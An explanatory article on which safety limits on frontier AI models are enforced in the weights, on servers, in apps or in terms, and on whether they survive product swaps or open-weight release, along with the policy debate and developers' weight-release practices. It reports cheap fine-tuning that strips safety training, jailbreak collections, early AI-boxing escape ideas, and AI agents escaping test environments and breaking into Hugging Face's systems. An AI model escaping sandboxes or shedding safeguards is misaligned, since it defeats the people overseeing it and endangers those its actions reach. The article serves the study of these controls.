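# Limits that remained on frontier AI models after they were given tools

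## The limits and where each is enforced

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The public first used these models as chatbots that answered typed questions with text. From 2023 on, the companies that build them also let them browse the web, run code and operate computers, but kept many restrictions. They held their strongest models on their own servers, checked who some of their customers were, released new systems to small groups first, capped how much each account could use, and built software that asks the user before it does anything drastic. Some of these restrictions apply wherever a model is used, while others apply only in one app, so a user can avoid them by choosing a different app.

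### Weights, APIs, tools and scaffolds

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. Closed weights stay on servers that the developer controls or approves, and outside software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which takes in a request and returns the model's output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one that its developer publishes with code and training data. The levels in between include an app with no API, an API, and an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model. The most important step here is the one that makes the weights downloadable.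 *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws the line at the same point, because the developer keeps some operational control until the weights are downloadable and has none afterward.

A language model on its own only produces text. With tool use, some of that text is a command, such as opening a web page or running a script, and a program around the model carries out the command and feeds the result back in. That program is called a scaffold, or harness. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) separates the scaffold from the environment (the files, browsers and databases where the work happens) and the platform (the commercial channel that delivers the product). Liu places approvals and tool permissions in the scaffold. An agent is a model that works in a loop inside a scaffold, planning, acting, checking the result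 and trying again.

Changing an agent's scaffold changes its abilities as well as the safety limits on it. Liu cites a demonstration in which an iterative loop raised the older GPT-3.5's score on the HumanEval coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored without a loop.

Early writers on AI risk assumed that people would keep a dangerous system in isolation, a strategy they called boxing. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes proposals to seal an AI in special hardware or in a simulated world. Another proposal was the Oracle, a boxed system that only answers questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly boxed Oracle affects the world through its answers. Vernor Vinge had argued in 1993 that a mind running millions of times faster than its keepers could give them advice that happened to set it free. *AGI Safety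 Literature Review* (2018) reports doubts that any box would hold a highly intelligent system, but also the view that boxes might be enough for weaker ones. Developers went on to connect their models to browsers, command lines and email, and this section covers the limits that remained.

### Four places

Some limits are built into a model's weights by training it to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. The model then tends to refuse those requests in any app that uses it, but it won't always do so. Anthropic's engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that defences in the model shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it could do. Bengio and colleagues mention a crowd-sourced collection of over 60,000 attacks that got leading models to break their developers' rules.

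Other limits are enforced on the developer's servers. Every request to a hosted model passes through them, so the developer can check who holds the account, run requests and replies through content classifiers (models that flag or block forbidden material), and cap the traffic from any one account. Identity checks, programmes for vetted users and staged rollouts are also enforced there, since each relies on a list of accounts that the server allows to do more. These limits work only if the weights are closed, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without going through the developer's servers.

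The app or scaffold enforces a third group of limits on the user's side. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical example. At launch it read files freely but asked for approval before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, in which the agent may write to its working folder and has no network access by default. Browser agents add blocklists of sites or tasks. Users can loosen many of these settings, and a permission prompt helps only if somebody reads it. According to Anthropic's telemetry, users approved roughly 93% of these prompts.

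The remaining limits are written into terms of service for hosted models and licences for downloadable ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with a usage policy attached. Such terms take effect only after somebody notices a breach and acts on it, and a developer who runs the server is well placed to do both.

These limits are better sorted by whether every request to the model has to pass through them, or only requests from the developer's own product, than by where the computer is located. When Claude runs code inside the claude.ai chat app, the code runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's infrastructure, not on the user's machine. But the container is part of the app, and a programmer who calls the same model through the API and runs the resulting code on a laptop doesn't use that container. It therefore counts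 with the user-side limits. So does an action classifier (a second model that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of the user), if the developer runs it only for its own app.

### Swapping the product and swapping the model

Swapping the product means using the same hosted model through someone else's scaffold. Requests still go to the developer's servers under some account, and the same weights produce the answers. Trained refusals, account checks, content classifiers, rate limits and the terms that the API customer accepted should therefore still apply, while the old app's prompts, sandbox and blocklist should be gone.

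Swapping the model means replacing the hosted model with an open-weight one. This loses some capability, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading open models are less than a year behind. Requests no longer reach the original developer, so the server-side limits should no longer apply. The user-side limits should normally stop applying too, because the developer's app is built around its own hosted model and the user needs another scaffold.

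In both cases, "go" means that the developer can no longer require the limit. Users may set up their own prompts and sandboxes, and many have good reason to.

A downloaded model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it until someone removes them, which is cheap. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo the techniques meant to make open weights resist tampering. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Most users don't need to do this themselves, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable the safeguards.

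Two things can limit this kind of misuse. The largest open models take a lot of hardware and skill to run and retrain, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect such misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which is harder for someone with the weights to reverse than a refusal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which filtering out biohazard text made a model over ten times more resistant to learning biohazard-related abilities through fine-tuning than safeguards added after the main training did.

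One objection is that closed models have the same weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack that worked on the open Llama-2 and, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, on the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is an exception to the claim that a model's refusals persist when it is used in a different product, because they may not persist for a customer who can fine-tune it. Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect such an attack and withdraw access, while a developer that has published its weights can do neither. The reply seems right, provided the provider monitors for such attacks.

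### An agent tidies a shared drive

Suppose an employee asks an agent to tidy a shared drive. The agent finds several hundred files that look like duplicates or leftovers and proposes to delete them.

The limits trained into the weights are unlikely to produce a refusal, because deleting old files is an ordinary chore. But according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the company puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. So the agent might stop to ask whether a folder of contracts holds spare copies or the signed originals, though the training doesn't guarantee it.

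The server-side checks look for abuse, so they probably let this careless clean-up request through. It comes from a valid account that is under its cap, and it contains nothing forbidden.

Deletion is limited on the user's side. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the user must click "Allow" before any permanent deletion and can attach a folder in a mode that permits reading and writing but not deleting. For its browser agent, Anthropic lists permanent deletion as a prohibited action. This difference between two products from the same developer is decent evidence that the limit is set in the product. Employers may also have a say, since on Enterprise plans Anthropic applies the more restrictive of an administrator's setting and a role's permissions.

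Which limits apply depends largely on how the drive is attached. Cowork runs code in an isolated environment, but Anthropic warns that isolation does not change what Claude can do through access the user has granted. If the agent reaches the drive through a connector (a link to an outside service) and the user has set the connector's tools to "Always allow", the automatic screening of actions skips those tools unless the connector marks them as destructive.

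On paper, the terms of service and the employer's own rules bear on who answers for lost files. They do not halt the command.

If the employee switches products and calls the same model from a third-party agent, the model's habit of asking and the account checks should still apply, but the deletion prompt and the no-delete folder should not. The new agent may have its own equivalent. *Agents deleting files outside workspace without confirmation?*, a thread on the user forum for the coding tool Cursor, recommends one such setting to a worried customer. If the employee also switches models, the account checks and classifiers disappear, and any habit of asking lasts only until whoever holds the weights changes it. The drive's permissions, which never depended on the AI developer, are the one limit that survives both changes. An employee whose login has no right to delete files on the drive cannot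 pass that right to any agent.

### The predictions

| Limit | Where it sits | After swapping the product | After swapping the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Weights | Stay | The new model has its own, which the holder can train away |
| Account and identity checks, including trusted access and staged rollout | Developer's servers | Stay | Go |
| Content classifiers | Developer's servers | Stay | Go |
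| Rate limits | Developer's servers | Stay | Go; hardware sets the pace |
| Permission prompts | User's side | Go, unless the new scaffold has its own | Same as for the product |
| Sandboxes that come with the app | User's side | Go, unless the new scaffold has its own | Same as for the product |
| Blocklists of sites and tasks | User's side | Go, unless the new scaffold has its own | Same as for the product |
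| Terms and licences | Paper | API terms still bind | The model's licence applies, and breaches are hard to see |

Switching products could remove more or fewer limits than the table shows. It would remove more if a developer runs some classifiers only on traffic from its own apps, and almost none if third-party agents closely copy the prompts and sandboxes. The last column also assumes that users run the model on their own machines. A company that hosts an open-weight model can impose checks through its servers and accounts, although a customer who dislikes them can take the same weights to another host.

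### What a developer can no longer do after release

Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses three powers over that copy:

- Monitoring. The developer cannot observe how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse, or trace a particular misuse back to its source, as Tse and colleagues set out.
- Updating. The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everybody at once. A fix to an open-weight model works only where the people running it choose to install it.
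- Revoking. The developer has no account to close and no way to recall the file. Download sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a determined one can find a copy elsewhere.

Toh and Jain divide the same powers more finely and add the ability to impose rate limits, investigate abuse and discontinue a model. The list suits their case for keeping frontier weights closed, but companies that publish weights accept it too. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. OpenAI stated in the model card for gpt-oss that determined attackers could fine-tune the models after release and that it would then be unable to add protections or withdraw access. It also told businesses that some of them would have to build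 extra safeguards to match those around its hosted models, which leaves the server-side work to whoever runs the copy. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, but the release cannot be undone.

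## Four views of what the limits achieve

Nearly everyone who argues about these limits accepts that a developer cannot take weights back once they are released, but they disagree about how much this matters. Some think that hosted access keeps dangerous abilities under control. Others think that it only delays attackers while handicapping defenders. A third group thinks that it mainly protects the companies that sell it, and a fourth would test each model and decide based on the results. The groups overlap, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, partly belongs to two of them.

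### Access that a developer can watch and withdraw

The fullest case for hosting a model predates ChatGPT. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, begins by describing a file of weights as both information, which anyone who has it can copy and alter, and a tool, which does useful work on the right computer. A developer who publishes the file gives away both, while one who puts the model behind an API lets people use the tool but keeps the information. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

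He calls the arrangement structured access. It needs controls on use, which govern who may use the system and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from getting round the rules by altering the system or building their own version. The use controls can be fine-grained. A developer who doesn't want a language model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from its training data, or keep the text and turn away customers who want to offer diagnoses. When OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models through an API, it allowed some uses, such as pulling keywords from a passage, forbade others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could enforce these rules because it saw the traffic, and it could change them later.

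Publishing only part of a system doesn't give this kind of control. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its makers worried about offensive replies, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't get any replies from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

Amodei made a similar argument in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. He wrote that open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because developers lose control over them on release. He ranked this second among his worries. His first was that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States has, which would be equally dangerous whether or not anyone published the weights. He also denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. US officials were reportedly considering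 a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, but Amodei thought it would do nothing to prevent misuse, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

OpenAI's position is less clear. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, a company spokesperson described open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, managing their risks and getting the most powerful tools to people who defend computer networks. The company had not explained how the framework would work. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists in the same month that "having more models is a good thing". OpenAI evidently wants to keep its best models on its own servers without being seen as opposed to open ones.

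Shevlane acknowledges that his argument is weaker if other people can easily reproduce a system, because they can then share it without the controls. Critics of hosted access say that this has already happened, or happens within months of each release. The best answer comes from Amodei, who proposes keeping powerful chips out of China and cracking down on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities). These measures amount to Shevlane's reproduction controls, applied by governments as well as by a single company. They would only delay reproduction, since Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. But a delay of a few months could help if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the new models can exploit.

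### Attackers delayed, defenders handicapped

Shevlane's critics begin by asking how much danger an open model adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this the marginal risk, meaning the extra risk to society compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. For example, an open language model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but it adds little risk if the same information is already on the internet.

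Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then shows what open models add, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, though it can't establish an increased risk by itself.

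The marginal-risk argument does not justify open release in every case, because the same method gave opposite results for two kinds of misuse. The marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws came out low, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could run the same searches on their own code first. The risk came out considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, the models could run on a phone or laptop, and people had already been harmed.

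It also examines closed models. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or from a thief. Kapoor and colleagues therefore doubt that a host could reliably identify malicious uses, however closely it watches.

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July, makes the political version of the case. Its signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies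 signed, including OpenAI, which joined late. Google is also on the later list, but Anthropic is not. Since two of the leading closed developers signed, signing the letter does not reliably indicate that a company publishes its strongest models.

This camp's best example is the attack on the download site Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the database company Neo4j, says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. His account is second-hand, but if it is right, limits meant to keep cyber abilities from attackers also kept them from a victim.

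Some security researchers have a related complaint about the vetted programmes that are supposed to prevent this. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reports that they said they did not understand what kind of access they had received. The institute also warns that focusing on closed models can distract from scaffolds, operators' skill and basic security such as proper authentication.

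Amodei disputed the letter's claim about defenders, arguing that biology may heavily favour the attacker. He said a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years in the best case, as the American Covid vaccine programme showed. This is the strongest objection to wide access, because giving defenders the same model doesn't shorten clinical trials or build factories.

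Kapoor and colleagues offer a partial reply by proposing defences at a later stage of the attack. They point out that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, so interventions further along may do more good than withholding a model. Email filters, for example, catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. This approach works well for email but less well for an engineered virus, where a single failure of the later defences could be catastrophic.

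The 2024 verdict may be out of date. Its low rating for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that stronger models would not sharply change the balance between attackers and defenders. At the time, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. In September 2026 Anthropic released a report arguing that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks (*Media Monitor*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its report doesn't settle the matter, but anyone who still rates the risk low needs evidence newer than 2024.

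### Limits that protect the seller

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks that the safety argument benefits the companies that make it. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. According to Sacks, Anthropic frightens the government into adopting strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which shut out start-ups and open models.

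He has since said more about how this would happen. In March 2026 he objected to what he called a "permissioning regime", in which companies would have to ask Washington before they released a model or sold advanced chips abroad, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). In August he compared a possible AI regulator to the DMV, the American office that licenses drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Amodei believes that frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, he wrote, whereas he himself believes it is "too powerful to centralize". Both remarks appear in Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

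That same month Sacks attacked voluntary safety standards, calling them a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI". FINRA is the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Benzinga (2026) reports that he expected the standards to become law and regulators then to demand the same of open and closed models despite their technical differences. This is the most concrete form of the charge. Only a developer that hosts its model can obey a seemingly neutral rule that every developer must monitor use and cut off abusers.

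Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. He added that open models only partly solve the problem of concentration, because training and running them still takes a great deal of computing power. Kahn agreed with him on the main point, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000, but granted that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

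Shevlane had answered the centralisation charge four years earlier. He argued that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it, but gives nobody a say in how other people use it. Publication may not help less powerful people much either. An employee can't use a worker-surveillance system on their employer, even if the software is freely available. He wanted governments or independent bodies to set the terms of access, so that developers don't decide alone.

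Max von Thun, the director of Open Markets Institute Europe, makes a version of the charge that most of these replies don't answer. He told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". But OpenAI and Anthropic spend huge sums, and he doubts they have much protection against cheaper rivals. He doesn't want them to form a "safety cartel" that decides which risks are acceptable and who may compete. Von Thun can therefore accept that a danger is real and that Amodei is sincere, and still object to Amodei's company judging that danger.

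The two critics want opposite remedies. Sacks wants less regulation, while von Thun points to the European Union's AI Act, which makes developers of the riskiest general-purpose models test them and report serious incidents. He also wants competition rules to stop companies from locking customers into their products. If von Thun is right, the conflict of interest is a reason for public rules, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's hostility to a regulator.

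Some supporters of open models also have a financial interest in them. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Meta makes its money from advertising, so releasing free models costs it little and undercuts rivals that charge for theirs, as NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* observes. Neither company's financial interest shows that its arguments for openness are wrong.

### Openness by tested risk

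*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that developers publish weights only where there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed. This would replace the general argument about open models with decisions about how widely each model should circulate, based on how safe it has proved to be.

Most models would stay open to everyone. If a frontier model crosses a defined danger threshold but has clear scientific value, its developer could offer downloads only to credentialed researchers, as medical archives such as UK Biobank do with sensitive data. The developer could also let researchers experiment in a closed environment without giving them the weights. Özcan and colleagues admit that there may be no safe way to open some future models, which would leave most of the world without them.

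Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests. One tool for this is a safety case, a document in which a developer makes a precise claim about a system's safety, gives evidence, and argues that the evidence supports the claim. The tests would also need to treat each danger separately. Özcan and colleagues compare two American reports on biological misuse. The National Academies of Sciences looked mainly at specialised tools, such as those for designing proteins, while the RAND Corporation looked at general language models. Both concluded that no current system could create a biological threat without human experts, but RAND considered the danger much more urgent. A government that read only one report might choose a quite different policy depending on which it read.

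The case for common tests is that without them, different models aren't held to the same standard. In 2025 Anthropic flagged that its Opus 4 model might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of an updated R1 model that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure what Anthropic tested for, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but nobody had applied one standard to both models.

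Amodei also holds this view. He wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for weaker ones, and says the results should determine whether open models pose a greater risk. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, examined his statement and came to a similar view, that regulation should address capability and risk and not treat openness alone as the problem.

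If a test misses something in an open model, the mistake is permanent. Özcan and colleagues themselves report that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that standard evaluations often fail to notice. A fair test of an open model therefore has to cover what others could turn it into, which is far harder than testing the model as released. Restricted downloads can also leak, because a credentialed researcher can pass on a copy. The best reply is that if the proposal restricts access too much, the error can be corrected by widening access as safeguards improve.

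Trust in the system also depends on who runs it. The Royal United Services Institute sees reasonable arguments for graded access but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it. A White House order of June 2026 is a poor answer to these questions because it provides for a government preview of models above a classified threshold. Which models are tested matters just as much. According to NDTV, the White House's framework for reviewing models before release reportedly covers only the most powerful closed systems, which would leave out the models for which testing before release matters most.

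### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about whether a limit withholds anything that attackers cannot get elsewhere. If a downloadable model can already do what a hosted one refuses to do, the refusal hinders attackers little and may hinder defenders a good deal. If the hosted model is well ahead, withholding its most dangerous abilities gives everyone else time to prepare. The answer probably differs from one misuse to another, as it did for Kapoor and colleagues. Settling the question would take dated comparisons of open and closed models on the same dangerous tasks, and evidence of how often hosts catch misuse.

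These arguments mostly concern what people can make a model do. Sandboxes, permission prompts and blocklists are also meant to stop an agent from harming its user or a bystander by mistake. Protecting a worker's files from an agent's careless clean-up is useful even if criminals have an equally strong model. The value of these limits depends on whether people read the prompts and whether the sandbox holds. The attack on Hugging Face is a bad sign, because the agents got out of a test environment that belonged to their own developer.

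If hosted access prevents an attack, the public benefits even if the company also makes money from hosting. The company's motive matters more when outsiders can't check whether a limit works. If a company keeps its tests and thresholds private, outsiders have to trust it, and its commercial interest is a fair reason for doubt. Motive also affects how long a limit will last, since a company that keeps one mainly because it is profitable is likely to drop it when it no longer is.

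## Which developers keep their weights closed

In December 2026 the leading American developers kept their strongest models on servers they controlled or approved. Several Chinese developers still published the weights of their strongest models, but Alibaba did not, and DeepSeek had just set conditions on publishing its own. In the table, "unconfirmed" marks a model whose weights may or may not be available to download.

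| Developer | Leading models | Weights | Other models with open weights | Change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 series | Closed | gpt-oss (August 2025) | None for flagships |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Closed | None | None |
| Google | Gemini series | Closed | Gemma series | None for flagships |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Closed | Llama series; Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Closed its flagship in April 2026 |
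| xAI | Grok 4 series | Closed, as far as is known | Grok-1, Grok 2.5 | None known |
| Mistral | Large 4 | Unconfirmed | Large 3 (December 2025) | Unconfirmed |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Closed | Qwen4-35B-A3B (December 2026) | Closed "Max" models since at least September 2025 |
| DeepSeek | V4 series | Open | Earlier models | Conditions on release since December 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July 2026), K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | K3 open; K3.1 Pro unconfirmed | Earlier Kimi models | None known |
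| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Open | Earlier GLM models | None known |
| Tencent | Hy4 (November 2026) | Unconfirmed | Earlier Hunyuan models | Unconfirmed |

The rows for xAI and Mistral are the least certain. xAI has published the weights of old Grok models after newer ones replaced them. Mistral published the weights of Large 3, so it might do the same for Large 4, but that is only a guess.

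OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been the most consistent in keeping their weights closed. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* described all three companies' models as closed-weight in December 2025, and DT Next's *AI Hegemony* said the same of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models in April 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, but it kept its flagship models closed. Google does much the same, publishing the weights of its Gemma models but not those of its flagship models.

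Meta built its reputation in AI on the downloadable Llama models, but in April 2026 it replaced them with the closed Muse Spark (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*). In August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged the United States to lower barriers to open models (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*). The Chinese search company Baidu moved the other way, from a closed-model strategy to publishing some of its flagship models (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*).

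### Alibaba's flagship and the filtered models

Alibaba's Qwen series is the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world. However, TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reports that Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November without weights and promised smaller open models from the same series.

Keeping Qwen4-Max's weights closed may be less of a reversal than it looks. Alibaba had not published Qwen3-Max's weights either, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* (September 2025). It is unclear whether the company published weights for Qwen 3.8, which came between the two. A list of very large Chinese models in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) has separate entries for Qwen 3.8 Max and "Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B", a name in the style of Alibaba's downloadable models. Closing Qwen4-Max was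 a reversal only if Alibaba had published those weights.

Alibaba also filtered material on offensive cyber operations out of the model's training data but kept material on defence and on finding vulnerabilities, according to InfoCity's *Alibaba представила флагманскую ИИ-модель Qwen4-Max с контекстом на 1 млн. токенов* (2026). Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg in November, found similar precautions at other developers. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August.

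Filtering is harder to undo than a trained refusal, so it makes most sense for downloadable models. But a model that can still find vulnerabilities can do part of an attacker's work. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method balanced cost and effectiveness but was "not perfect". Independent tests on attack tasks would measure how much ability these models lost.

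Ding and Anderson connect the changes to a government proposal to restrict AI exports. The timing fits, but the companies had other reasons for caution. The security firm CrowdStrike had said in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of banned or restricted exports. The draft would ban some of these exports outright. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) names the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents built for settings such as national defence. Ding and Anderson add tools that can attack critical infrastructure or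 government networks.

Most powerful general models would face a licence requirement instead. ChinaTalk explains that a model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. No Chinese model was thought to have reached that figure by 20 October, and the largest stood at about a fifth of it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters (individual weights). Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
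- It ranks in the global top ten on some measure. The measures include overall performance, safety and volume of use, and the draft doesn't name a ranking body, so this test could catch almost any prominent model.

The controls would cover weights and private source code, but not technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government plans streamlined procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licensing. Later releases might therefore not be blocked either, depending on how automatic the licensing is in practice.

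*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the ministry said foreigners could keep using certain Chinese AI services through websites and APIs. Putting a covered model on a server abroad would still count as an export, though it might qualify for an automatic licence if the Chinese provider owned the server. Keeping the weights of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max closed may therefore not exempt it from the rules entirely, since the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and Alibaba lists API prices for Singapore and Virginia.

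The ministries took comments until 15 November, and Ding and Anderson still called the proposal a draft later that month. One part, in effect since October, requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk.

The draft is not a Chinese campaign against open models. President Xi Jinping had told a conference in July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", although he also warned about AI in the same speech, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). But Meinhardt and Nong, who wrote the Stanford brief, had cautioned in December 2025 that state support for open weights might not last. A licence requirement would give officials a say over each large release, even if they approved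 nearly all of them.

### DeepSeek's conditions for release

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in July 2026 that the company's strongest future models would stay open. According to DonanımHaber's *Amerikalıları zora sokabilir*, he also said that DeepSeek used the same models internally that it released to the public. On 3 December the company published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which repeats the commitment to open weights but attaches conditions.

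DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. For each risk area, DeepSeek places a new model in one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models, rather than using an overall benchmark ranking, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains.

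| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | Red-line analysis, committee approval, and a documented safety margin |

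A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after precautions. Suppose a new model is weaker at biology than the best open model but equals the best closed ones at hacking. It would be L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek could publish it only after recording a sufficient margin for cyberattacks. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). At L2 it must also consider releasing the model in stages, as IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports.

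DeepSeek assesses downloadable models separately from those it offers through its website and API. Before it publishes a model's weights, it tests the model without the safeguards that run on its servers (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This is closer to how an outsider would run the model, but the test would still understate the danger if the model kept its trained refusals.

The comparison with existing open models turns the marginal-risk argument into a company rule, but the L1 ceiling rises each time Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a stronger model. DeepSeek may then publish more with less scrutiny. If its competitors reasoned the same way, the companies could reach a dangerous level together through small steps. L3 is the main safeguard against this because it requires a margin below a red line, however strong the other models are.

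That safeguard is hard to check from outside because DeepSeek keeps the record of the margin internally. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the company's new ethics committee has at least seven members from its management, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts only when necessary.

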